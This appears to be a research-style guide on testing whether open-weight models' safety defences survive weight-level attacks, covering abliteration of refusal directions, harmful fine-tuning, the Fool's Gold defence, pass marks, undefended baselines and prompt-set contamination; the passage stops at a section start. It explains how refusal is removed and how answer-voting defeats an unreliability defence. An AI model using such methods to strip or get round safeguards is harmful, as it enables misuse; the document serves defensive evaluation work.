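# How to test whether an open-weight model's safety defences survive weight-level attacks

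## Weight-level attacks and the defences released against them

A large language model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers set during training, called weights or parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps this file and lets users reach the model only through the developer's own chatbot or programming interface, whereas an open-weight model's file is published for anyone to download, run and change. A weight-level attack is a change to the weights that makes the model stop refusing harmful requests.

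Several research groups have responded with release-time defences, which a developer applies to a model before publishing its weights. These defences are meant to limit what an attacker gains by editing the weights, but it is easy to mismeasure whether they work. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues point out in *INSEP* (2026) that a model that answers harmful requests with gibberish can get the same low harm score as one that refuses them.

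### Why nobody can take a published model back

The provider of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, limit how often a customer uses it, watch for misuse and cut off access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer loses these controls when it publishes a model's weights. The developer can ship filters with the weights, but users can easily switch them off. Users can run the model without an account or a central server, so no one can monitor use centrally. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than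 three million times a month.

Z.ai, a Chinese company, acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modify or use its GLM-5.3 model once the weights were public, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for stress-testing open-weight models, sorts defences by when they act: before release, while someone is training the model further, or afterwards as a repair. The last two kinds need somebody in control of the further training, such as a company that sells it as a service. Nobody controls what strangers do with downloaded weights, so the only defences left are those the developer built in before release.

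### Refusal and its removal

A model picks up most of its knowledge, including hazardous knowledge, from an enormous body of text during pretraining. In a second, much smaller stage, the developer trains it with example answers or with preferences between answers until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. This stage changes how the model responds to requests but removes little of what it knows. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

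Abliteration exploits that gap. While a model processes a prompt, each layer represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a high-dimensional space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared these points for harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a refusal direction, the one that best separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. Suppressing the signal along that direction made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Abliteration makes the suppression permanent by editing the weights. It needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers, and it did little damage to other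 abilities in these models.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that models can perform measurably worse after their refusal behaviour is removed, and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models. However, it also reports that removing refusal has already worked on a model with a trillion parameters.

Later work disputes whether one direction is enough. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions had as many as five dimensions and appeared in all the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compares them by cosine similarity, which is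 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

The same experiments gave evidence against a single refusal direction but also some support for it. Pushing a model along any of the 11 directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core, with additional parts specific to each category.

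The strongest counterexample is GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that, among single directions that left the model's text coherent, the most effective turned only 4 percent of held-out refusals into answers. Another direction removed refusal in 88 percent of cases, but only by making the output incoherent.

GPT-OSS-20B is vulnerable to weight edits. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) tested a defence on eight models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and scored each one only after a weight edit had passed a preset check that it worked. Brugere and colleagues describe newer attacks that remove several directions at once, one of which broke a defence that had withstood the single-direction edit. The number of directions removed therefore matters when testing a defence, because removing one direction is only the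 oldest of a growing number of attacks.

### Fine-tuning and jailbreaks

Besides editing the weights, an attacker can use harmful fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on material chosen to make it comply. A few harmful examples can be enough, and even training on innocent material can accidentally weaken refusal. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the attack more laborious. Fine-tuning can also teach the model new knowledge, which abliteration cannot.

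In a prompt jailbreak, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and either finds a wording that gets the model to comply or forces the first words of its answer and lets it continue from there. Older safety benchmarks concentrate on jailbreaks partly because they also work on closed models.

Results against one of these attacks carry over poorly to the others. Russinovich trained his defended models to behave like the originals until someone edits them, so by design they resist jailbreaks no better than the originals do. Brugere and colleagues don't test harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat with its own defences. Hossain and colleagues cover a good deal of fine-tuning, but under the broader term "tampering", which also includes changes to a model's internal representations while it runs. A claim that a defence "resists tampering" may therefore rest on any of several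 quite different experiments.

### How common stripped models have become

Refusal-stripped models are now common outside laboratories. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies of such models, in one large public repository between January 2024 and early March 2026. Producers published about 89 originals a month for the first 22 months and about 338 a month after that, once automation had lowered the skill required. Deleting an original does not remove its copies.

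An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The number of newly created ones grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. This survey's total and 10a Labs' total come from separate searches and do not form a single series, though both indicate steep growth. Both also measure supply. 10a Labs counted repositories, which can hold duplicates of the same weights, and used a language model to sort them.

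There is less evidence on how people use stripped models. 10a Labs reviewed 1,643 public software projects that integrate or recommend one, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The pilot benchmark behind *Guardrails Under Test* included two stripped models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorist activity. The full sample of 27 models refused 57 percent of requests outright.

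Weight-level attacks become more dangerous as open-weight models become more capable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the most capable open-weight model in its cybersecurity tests, released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar lag for a newer model, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. On these figures, a skill that a closed provider now guards with filters and monitoring will be available in a downloadable model within about half a year.

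Open weights let outside researchers study models close to the frontier, and let institutions and states run capable systems on their own machines and under their own law. Ending the publication of weights in response to these attacks would sacrifice those considerable benefits. Despite its alarmed tone, *Guardrails Under Test* explicitly makes no case against open models. It calls for refusal that an attacker cannot remove without destroying the capability that made the model worth taking, and argues that no developer of open-weight models has convincingly demonstrated this in public.

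### Three aims for a defence

The most familiar aim of a release-time defence is to make refusal survive the attack. Researchers try to do this by training the model against simulated attacks, by spreading refusal more widely through the model's responses, or by blurring or disguising the signal from which an attacker estimates the refusal direction. But an attacker who has the defended weights can estimate the direction again, from different prompts or at a different layer. Brugere and colleagues argue that much earlier work hardened refusal against one particular estimate. If an attack does remove refusal, this kind of defence does not limit the content the model produces.

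Russinovich assumes that the attacker will remove refusal and tries to make the answers unreliable instead. His method trains the model under a simulated weight edit to give fluent answers with a critical element wrong, while separate training terms keep the unattacked model close to its original behaviour. Many answers will still be right, but he argues that acting on an answer in these fields takes time and money, so a source loses its value if it is often wrong and its errors are unmarked.

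The argument depends on the attacker having no independent source of correct information and on the undefended original never becoming public, since an attacker who could get the original would attack that instead. The second condition limits the method to models whose weights have not yet been released.

A developer can also try to build a model that never learns hazardous knowledge, so that removing its refusals exposes none. Hossain and colleagues call such safeguards "ignorance-based", as opposed to refusal-based. The usual method is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, costs less, but the knowledge has repeatedly come back. Casper and colleagues collect mixed evidence on filtering. Some experiments sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, while one implementation on gpt-oss had no useful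 effect. Filtering seems to hold up better when it removes a whole scientific domain than when it targets a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. It seems unlikely to work for cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge, and it can't help a model that has already been pretrained.

These aims call for different evidence, and a single score for "harmfulness after attack" would treat them all alike. If an attacked model starts answering hazardous requests, a defence meant to preserve refusal has failed. A defence meant to make answers unreliable takes effect only when the model answers, so its success depends on whether those answers are wrong. The success of data filtering depends on whether the model has hazardous knowledge that an attack could bring out.

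### Four versions of one model

Any test has to separate the effect of the defence from that of the attack. Russinovich does this by comparing four versions of each model that differ only in whether they have the defence and whether they have been attacked.

| Version | Defence | Attack | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | Normal refusals and general ability, against which to measure the cost of the defence |
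| Attacked original | no | yes | The undefended floor: what an attacker gets without any defence |
| Defended | yes | no | The model that the developer would publish and ordinary users would meet |
| Attacked defended | yes | yes | What an attacker gets in spite of the defence |

The attacked original is the easiest version to leave out, but the attacked defended model's score means little without it. Language models make mistakes about chemistry and biology even without a defence, and a clumsy weight edit can add more. In the seven models that met Russinovich's criteria, 51 to 90 percent of the attacked defended model's answers contained a flaw that a judge rated as fatal. The attacked originals also made such errors, so the defence itself accounted for 27 to 84 percentage points.

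The attack must also be computed separately for the original and the defended model. An edit computed on the original and copied to the defended model may fail only because the defence has moved the refusal direction. A real attacker would have only the published weights and would compute the edit from those. Russinovich therefore derives the attack anew from each defended model.

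## Stating the claim, the comparison and the pass marks in advance

The claim "the defence works" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who is attacking, what resources they have, which result would count as failure or how big a change would matter. A developer who settles those points after seeing the results can make almost any defence pass. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore has developers start by writing down what a safeguard must prevent, ideally along with the attackers and assumptions they have in mind.

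### The attacker is part of the claim

A threat model describes an attacker's aims, access and resources. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) gave one in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* for TAR, an early defence against harmful fine-tuning. Their attacker has the weights and a limited computing budget, for example enough for 500 training steps, where a step is one round of updates to the weights. They excluded jailbreaks and assumed that nobody would spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost, since anyone who could afford that could train a model without safeguards.

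*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this kind of claim exact. The attacker has a set of training examples and a protocol, which fixes the parameters they may change, the training algorithm, the size of its steps and any random sampling. A loss L measures how far the model still is from reproducing the examples, so the attacker wants it low. The model's resistance is the number of steps the attack needs:

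τ = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ ε }

θₜ is the weights after t steps, E is the average over the attack's random choices, and ε is the loss at which the attack counts as successful. If the loss never gets that low, τ is infinite. The claim "this model resists tampering" can then be stated as "τ is above 500 for these examples and this protocol", and a different protocol needs a new measurement. The formula does not cover abliteration, which takes no training steps.

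In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models defended against harmful fine-tuning, using simpler, well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. Success rates on three benchmarks rose from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. This refutes the broad claim that the models were safe to release, but not a claim about fine-tuning alone.

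The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the method. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. But they could use such information when it was in the prompt, as it would be if the model had a search tool, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. Filtering therefore works much better against an attacker who relies on what the model has learned than against one who can look things up.

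Russinovich distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those with no verified facts, those who can check facts that the model proposes, and those with another source that supplies correct facts. His main claim excludes the third kind. An outside source makes a large difference. When he fine-tuned one defended model that had been attacked on answers from a different stripped model, the fatal-flaw rate fell from 83 to 30 percent.

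What the threat model assumes about the attacker can decide a verdict. Russinovich set a ceiling of 0.05 on how much an attacker may gain by using surface features to pick out the sound answers. A text classifier trained on correctly labelled answers gained 0.063. He does not count that as a failure, because his attacker has no such labels. Excluding the result is reasonable if the attacker is a lone novice, but doubtful if the attacker is a group with a trained chemist.

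Developers' own policies are seldom this specific. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks from their models. Magic describes a cyber attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others give only labels such as "low-skilled", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such policy, although they have the least control over their models after release.

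Zhang proposes that evaluators fix six attributes of the attacker beforehand: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These choices can change the result of the test. For example, a defence that holds when a hurried attacker samples five answers to a question may fail when a more patient attacker samples a hundred.

### A measure for each aim

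Each of the three aims for a defence needs its own primary measure.

| Aim of the defence | Primary measure, after the attack | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal survives | Harm score on held-out hazardous requests | Whether responses are coherent and to the point; over-refusal; general ability |
| Answers become unreliable | Fatal-flaw rate, minus the undefended floor | Refusal, helpfulness and general ability before the attack |
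| The model lacks the knowledge | Accuracy on questions about the hazardous field, after a stated amount of fine-tuning | Accuracy in other fields; results when the prompt supplies the knowledge |

Tamirisa and colleagues used two of these measures because they built both kinds of safeguard. For refusal, they counted how often jailbreaks succeeded after the attack. For knowledge, they counted errors on WMDP, multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They also measured general ability because, as they pointed out, a developer could make a model very resistant to attack by overwriting it with noise.

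Brugere and colleagues build that precaution into their main score. They multiply three numbers: one minus the harm score; the lowest of coherence, directness and one minus over-refusal; and the share of the original model's general knowledge that survives. Because the second number is the lowest of its three measures, a defence can't offset incoherent responses by doing well on the other two. On harm alone, a defence called AMRA looked excellent on the small model Gemma-2-2B, with a harm score of 0.007, but only 17 percent of that model's responses addressed the question.

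A compliance classifier, which labels whether a model went along with a request, makes the opposite mistake when the defence is meant to make the model's answers unreliable. Russinovich reports that such a classifier gives an attack success rate of almost 100 percent on his defended models. The attacked models do comply, but an evaluator who used only this classifier would conclude that the defence had failed completely, even though the fatal-flaw rate shows a large effect.

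A model can also comply with a request but answer it incorrectly without any deliberate deception. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent.

### Fool's Gold and its pass marks

Fool's Gold, a defence Russinovich published in August 2026, is a useful example because he set numerical pass marks for it. The developer first attacks the original model and collects its answers to hazardous requests. The attacked original then rewrites each answer so that one critical element is wrong and the rest reads as before. The developer trains the model to give these rewritten answers under the simulated weight edit. In a second stage, the developer repeatedly attacks the partly trained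 model, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer those a judge found fatally flawed over those that would still have worked.

A finished model passes if it meets four marks.

| Quantity | Version of the model | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal-flaw rate on hazardous requests | Attacked defended | at least 0.40 |
| Refusal of hazardous requests | Defended | at least 0.85 |
| Rise in denial of benign requests | Defended, compared with original | at most 0.10 |
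| Loss on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems | Defended, compared with original | at most 2 percentage points |

Only the first mark measures the benefit. The other three rule out a model that achieves the benefit but has stopped refusing harmful requests, turns away ordinary users or can no longer do arithmetic. A model can miss a mark, as the smallest in the Qwen3.5 family did with a fatal-flaw rate of only 0.202.

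A pass mark also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, benign denial rose by 0.085, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.111. Russinovich explicitly counts this as a pass based on the point estimate. The same measurement would fail if the whole interval had to lie below 0.10, so testers should include the rule in the claim beforehand.

Before training a defence, Russinovich screened each original model to see whether attacking it produced harmful content. He checked or reproduced publicly available stripped versions, and a judge had to find enough true critical elements in the attacked original's answers to meet a preset threshold. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge will give wrong answers with or without a defence, so a high fatal-flaw rate would not show that the defence worked.

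These pieces make "Fool's Gold works" a claim that a test could contradict. The claim covers an attacker who computes a fresh abliteration from the published weights and has no other source of correct hazardous information. It holds if at least 40 percent of the answers this attacker gets to held-out chemical and biological requests contain a fatal flaw, and the unattacked model stays within the other three pass marks. The claim still lacks a comparison with the undefended model.

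### Subtracting the undefended floor

Subtracting the undefended floor, here the attacked original's fatal-flaw rate, from the attacked defended model's rate leaves the part that the defence can take credit for. Two of Russinovich's models show how much this changes the picture:

- gpt-oss-20b: 0.726 − 0.452 = 0.274
- gemma-4-31B: 0.857 − 0.018 = 0.839

The first terms are fairly close and both are far above 0.40, but the differences are far apart. Without any defence, gpt-oss-20b already gave fatally flawed answers 45 percent of the time, so the attacked original would have cleared the 0.40 mark. The mark alone therefore does not test whether the defence had any effect, and a claim of this kind should also set a minimum difference.

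A high floor limits how large the difference can get, so the proportional fall in answers without a fatal flaw is also worth checking. Their share fell by half on gpt-oss-20b, from 54.8 to 27.4 percent, and by about 85 percent on gemma-4-31B, from 98.2 to 14.3 percent. The defence did less on gpt-oss-20b whether the change is measured in percentage points or proportionally, though the gap between the models is narrower when measured proportionally.

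The difference is also less certain than the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the 95 percent interval for the difference is 0.119 to 0.429. On 100 prompts not used in development, the fatal-flaw rate was 0.632, still well above the pass mark, but the difference was only 0.135. Both terms depend on a judge, and recalibrating that judge against a human expert roughly halves the estimated gains.

A floor set for one model cannot be reused for another. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that more capable models lost less accuracy. The most capable, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little accuracy under nearly all the jailbreaks. These were prompt attacks on closed models, so the figures do not apply to abliteration, but they make it risky to assume that a newer model will make as many mistakes under attack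 as an older one did.

A developer can't decide whether to publish a model from a low rate of usable answers alone. For that decision, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the risk that exists without the model from the risk with the safeguarded model available. Its baseline is a world in which nobody has the model, whereas Russinovich's is an undefended model under attack. A defence can therefore do very well against Russinovich's baseline even though releasing the model adds risk.

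### What the harmless marker shows

The subtraction shows that the attacked defended model makes more errors than the attacked original, but not that training under a simulated attack makes those errors depend on the attack. Russinovich tested this causal claim on Qwen3-14B with a harmless marker, a fixed string of text unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

He trained two groups of models to begin their responses to certain prompts with the marker. One group learned this during a simulated abliteration, and the other learned it in the ordinary state. Both groups had the same training terms to preserve refusals and benign behaviour. Each group had three models, each trained from a different seed. He measured the average probability of the marker on 101 held-out prompts per seed, before and after an independently computed attack.

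| Training | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Under simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary | 78.31% | 0.14% |

The attack switched off the behaviour learned in ordinary training and switched on the behaviour learned under simulated attack. The two groups differed only in the state in which they learned the marker, so that state must account for the reversal. If abliteration brought out whatever a model had recently learned, the figure at the bottom right of the table would be high. The pattern held for every seed, although one seed accounts for nearly all of the 0.55 percent.

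However, the marker is far simpler than a plausible but false laboratory procedure. A model can produce the marker without drawing on any knowledge, whereas a false answer has to displace a true one that is still stored in the model's weights. Russinovich therefore says that the experiment does not establish that errors in hazardous answers have the same cause, and it covers only one model. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but evidence that the defence works has to come from the fatal-flaw rates.

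### Is a mark of 0.40 enough?

A defence can meet the first mark even if 60 percent of an attacker's answers have no fatal flaw. That sounds weak for a defence against help with chemical or biological weapons, and there is no obvious reason to choose 0.40 rather than 0.30 or 0.70. There is no outside standard for choosing the number, and GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

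Russinovich replies with his argument about trust: errors that carry no mark spoil the whole source, even if most of its answers are sound.

The argument holds for an attacker who acts on a single answer. It weakens when the attacker can compare many answers, because true details tend to recur while false ones may vary. Russinovich tested this by taking a majority vote on each critical element across 64 answers per request. On models early in their training, with fatal-flaw rates of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, the vote got every critical element right for 83 to 92 percent of the requests. The defence therefore gave almost no protection against this attacker at fatal-flaw rates just below the pass mark.

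Meeting the pass mark did not reliably fix the problem. The finished Qwen3.5-27B passed with a rate of 0.508, but voting still recovered complete procedures for 62.5 percent of the requests. When the attacker kept only the results with a decisive vote, 13 of 24 remained and all 13 were correct. On that model, the errors can't be identified from a single answer, but comparing answers exposes them. Voting was much less effective against Qwen3-14B, which had a rate of 0.899, and recovered complete procedures for 8.3 percent of the 24 requests tested.

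The choice of 0.40 as the pass mark is less of a problem than its application only to single answers. Russinovich reports the voting results but sets no pass mark for them, and he concedes that the evidence on Qwen3.5-27B supports only a claim about single answers. A developer who wants to say that an attacked model is worthless as a source would also have to set a pass mark for the share of requests on which the strongest method of combining answers within the attacker's budget succeeds.

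### What "registered" means when the rules can change

Russinovich calls his pass marks "registered", meaning that he wrote down each rule before making the measurement it governs and dated any later amendment. The rules could therefore change, but registration still prevents the worst abuse, which is setting the threshold at 0.35 after seeing a fatal-flaw rate of 0.38.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, shows why a threshold chosen after seeing the data can't confirm a prediction. Fafuła tested whether abliteration alters decisions unrelated to refusal by having models predict weekly share price movements. The registered prediction concerned how often models would report a confidence of 0.45 or less, but hardly any ever did, so there was almost nothing to compare. A threshold of 0.60, chosen after seeing the data, gave a clear effect in one model family, in the opposite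 direction to the prediction. Fafuła reports the original prediction as unconfirmed and the new result as exploratory, meaning it suggests a hypothesis for somebody else to test.

*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) argues that departing from a plan can make a test more or less severe, and that researchers should report each departure and assess its effect. Fafuła also departed from the registered plan by treating all decisions in the same week as related, which is a more cautious way to calculate uncertainty.

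Readers can make that assessment only if they can see when the change happened. As metaresearch.nl's *Multi-Stage Registration* points out, a researcher who declares deviations at the end may be honest, but everyone else has to take that on trust. Medicine has a working alternative in PROSPERO, a public register of plans for systematic reviews. According to *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO*, researchers who amend a plan must give a reason, and the register keeps earlier versions available through dated links. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations, likewise records whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before the evaluation was built, and whether it stated the intended claims.

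Russinovich publishes lists of files with their hashes, short codes that change whenever a file does. An outsider can use the hashes to confirm that a file is the one he used. A hash proves when a rule was written only if somebody else recorded it at the time, so a developer who wants credit for registering a plan in advance should deposit the plan and every amendment with a third party.

Under his registered rules, he had to downgrade the voting result for the largest Qwen3.5 model to exploratory. The test counted as valid only if voting could rebuild at least half of the procedures from the undefended model's answers. It passed the automated check, but human reviewers who did not know which answers they were reading then put the share rebuilt at 29 and 38 percent on two sets of answers.

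## Choosing hazardous prompts and dividing them into groups

A pass mark such as a fatal-flaw rate of 0.40 applies to an average over particular prompts. Changing some of those prompts can change the average even if the model, the defence and the attack stay the same, so a claim that a model passes has to specify the prompts as well as the attacker. Russinovich builds his test set in stages, most of which narrow what the final figure covers.

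### From public benchmarks to usable prompts

He starts by selecting hazardous requests for procedures, such as a synthesis or a series of construction steps, from eight public safety benchmarks. This choice suits a defence that works by getting one critical element of a procedure wrong. Persuasive text has no such element, and when he later tests some requests for it, the defence makes no visible difference to the answers.

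The next step is to screen the prompts for refusal. Russinovich samples the original model on each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the model refuses every time. Between 73 and 99 percent of prompts passed this screen, depending on the model. The original model answered the rest at least once. A defence designed to preserve the unattacked model's behaviour can't prevent those answers, so the result applies only to requests that the original model consistently refused. For a model near the bottom of that range, this excludes roughly a quarter of the hazardous requests in the pool, and a developer should report that share next to the fatal-flaw rate.

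Brugere and colleagues use a similar screen when training their own defence, INSEP, which makes harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. They train the defended model to preserve refusals only on prompts that the original model refuses, so that training doesn't add new refusals.

Without a screen, a tester can mistake ordinary compliance for the effect of an attack. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, put the same 972 harmful prompts to every model in a comparison of older and newer releases. The unattacked originals refused between 55.7 and 89.9 percent of them. At the low end, Mistral-Small-2409 was already going along with more than four in ten harmful requests. Young corrects for this after the fact with a measure called conditional refusal retention:

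retention = prompts that both the original and the attacked model refuse ÷ prompts that the original refuses

Screening prompts separately for each model gives each one a slightly different test set, which makes the models harder to compare. Retention allows every model to be tested on the same prompts, but its denominator still varies from model to model.

Prompts that pass the refusal screen then go to the attacked original, to check that it can answer them. A judge rates each answer for its fit to the request, risk, detail and technical correctness, and Russinovich keeps the prompt only if the answer reaches a minimum on all four. This limits the claim to hazards the model knows something about. It also removes requests on which the attacked original would have failed anyway, which tends to lower the undefended floor and leave more room for the defence to show a difference. That difference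 therefore describes only some of the requests an attacker might make, those that the attacked original can answer usefully.

The check is fairly loose because a prompt can pass with just one good answer, which allows an undefended floor as high as that of gpt-oss-20b.

When the defence is data filtering, the tester needs to run the same check on a comparable model trained on unfiltered data to decide which questions to keep. Running it on the filtered model would throw out the very questions that the filtering had made unanswerable.

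The resulting sets are fairly small. The Qwen3.5 models shared 263 training prompts and 94 validation prompts, and Qwen3-14B had 74 validation prompts.

### Balancing categories and sources

Russinovich balances the hazard categories across his splits before training begins. Otherwise a defence might be trained mostly on chemical requests and tested mostly on biological ones, and testers couldn't tell whether a poor result came from a failure to generalise or from the uneven split. Balancing also changes what the average result means, because the tester chooses how much each category counts, regardless of what attackers request most.

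A prompt set that is balanced across harm categories can still come mostly from one source. Brugere and colleagues drew their basic pool of 1,627 harmful training prompts from three benchmarks and spread the selection over harm categories, but 1,483 of the prompts (91 percent) came from BeaverTails.

Young's results for Google's Gemma models show how much a single source can matter. The quantity in question is the share of harmful prompts that a model still refuses after an attack, averaged over three attacks that remove refusal directions. Over all 972 prompts, the newer Gemma-4-31B kept 4.7 percentage points more refusal than the older Gemma-2-27B. On 200 requests for malicious code, from a bank that Young had compiled, it kept 49.3 points more. On the other 772 prompts, from four public benchmarks, it kept 6.8 points less:

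(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) ÷ 972 ≈ 4.7

Leaving out the code requests therefore reverses the result, making the newer model the easier one to strip of its defences. Code requests made up 21 percent of the set. With the same results within each group, any share below about 12 percent would also have reversed the result, and there is no obviously correct share.

Part of this pattern was there before any attack. The unattacked newer model's refusal rate was 27.0 points higher than its predecessor's on the code requests and 5.7 points lower on the public prompts. The overall figure was fragile for another reason. One of the three attacks had failed outright on the newer model, and without that attack the overall difference was −1.1 points.

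The effect sometimes has the same direction in both groups of prompts. In the OLMo family, the newer model kept more refusal than the older one, by 45.2 points on the public sets and 4.8 points on the code requests. A tester can find out whether the direction is the same only by reporting each source separately, and a pooled average is hard to defend when the direction differs.

### Exact copies, near copies and clusters

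Public benchmarks overlap, so test prompts that look new may already appear in the collection used to develop the attack. Young compared all 972 harmful test prompts with the 520 prompts in the public collection that supplied the attack's search data, and found that 44 of the test prompts (4.5 percent) matched. The attack used this search data to estimate refusal directions and choose among candidate edits.

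| Source of test prompts | Prompts | Exact matches | Approximate matches | Share matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 11 | 6 | 17.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 | 1 | 8.3% |
| HarmBench | 159 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Malicious-code bank | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 972 | 36 | 8 | 4.5% |

Nearly all the overlap came from two sources, and a spot check on either of the last two sources would have found none. The code bank had no overlap partly because Young's selection had already excluded items taken from the attack's collection or from JailbreakBench.

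Young kept the 44 prompts, flagged them and reported results with and without them. Two of the 21 comparisons between an older and a newer model under the same attack lost statistical significance without these prompts. Both had been close to the threshold, with adjusted p-values of 0.041 and 0.048, so the smaller sample alone might have made them non-significant, even if the overlap had not distorted the results.

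An exact check compares prompts after tidying away trivial differences in form. For approximate matches, Young required two prompts to be similar both as sets of words and as strings of characters. The word measure is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of words in the two prompts, and J is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Young set the minimum at 0.6 for words and 0.8 for characters.

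To take a harmless example, such a rule flags "How do I bake sourdough bread at home?" and "How can I bake sourdough bread at home?", which share seven of nine distinct words (J = 0.78). It misses "What is the method for making a sourdough loaf in my own kitchen?", which asks for the same thing but shares only one of twenty distinct words with the first question (J = 0.05).

To catch rewordings, a tester has to compare meanings. Brugere and colleagues did this when creating rewordings to expand their pool from 1,627 to 5,056 prompts. They paraphrased prompts or translated them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back, and kept a candidate only if one model classified it as equivalent to the source prompt and another still classified it as unsafe. A tester could run the same equivalence check between the training and test prompts to find reworded copies.

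Finding near copies helps only if the tester then keeps them together. If a tester assigns each prompt to the test split at random with a probability of 30 percent, two near copies end up in different splits 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and a set of five is divided 83 percent of the time. The copy in the test split then measures memorisation, although the tester reports it as generalisation. Testers can prevent this by grouping similar prompts into clusters first and assigning each whole cluster to one split. Generated paraphrases belong in the cluster of the prompt they came from, unless the tester puts them in a separate, labelled group.

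In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied guardrail probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag harmful prompts. In the first phase, they only removed duplicate texts before shuffling. The resulting splits shared no identical text, but eight pairs of prompts across splits differed only in capital letters or spacing. Three of those pairs had one prompt in a probe's training data and the other in its evaluation data. In the second phase, they kept each cluster of prompts within one split.

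A check for copied test prompts can also miss copies outside the field it covers. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model on public conversation data after removing every example whose prompt appeared word for word in their test materials. This removed 7,598 examples from one corpus and 2,243 from another. They checked only the field marked as the prompt, so some evaluation items remained in other user turns of the conversations in the first corpus.

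Russinovich does not mention removing duplicates when he divides his pool of prompts, although JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are both among his eight sources. Some of the prompts he counts as never trained may therefore be near copies of trained ones, but the effect on his results is probably small. On Qwen3-14B, the fatal-flaw rate was 0.939 on trained prompts and 0.899 on never-trained ones. Young found that 17 percent of the prompts in JailbreakBench were copies. If the same share of Russinovich's never-trained prompts were copies with the same rate as trained prompts, the rate on the others would still be 0.891.

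### What each group of prompts can show

After handling the duplicates, the tester divides the prompts into strata, which are groups defined by their relation to the training data. The tester uses each stratum to rule out a different explanation for a good score.

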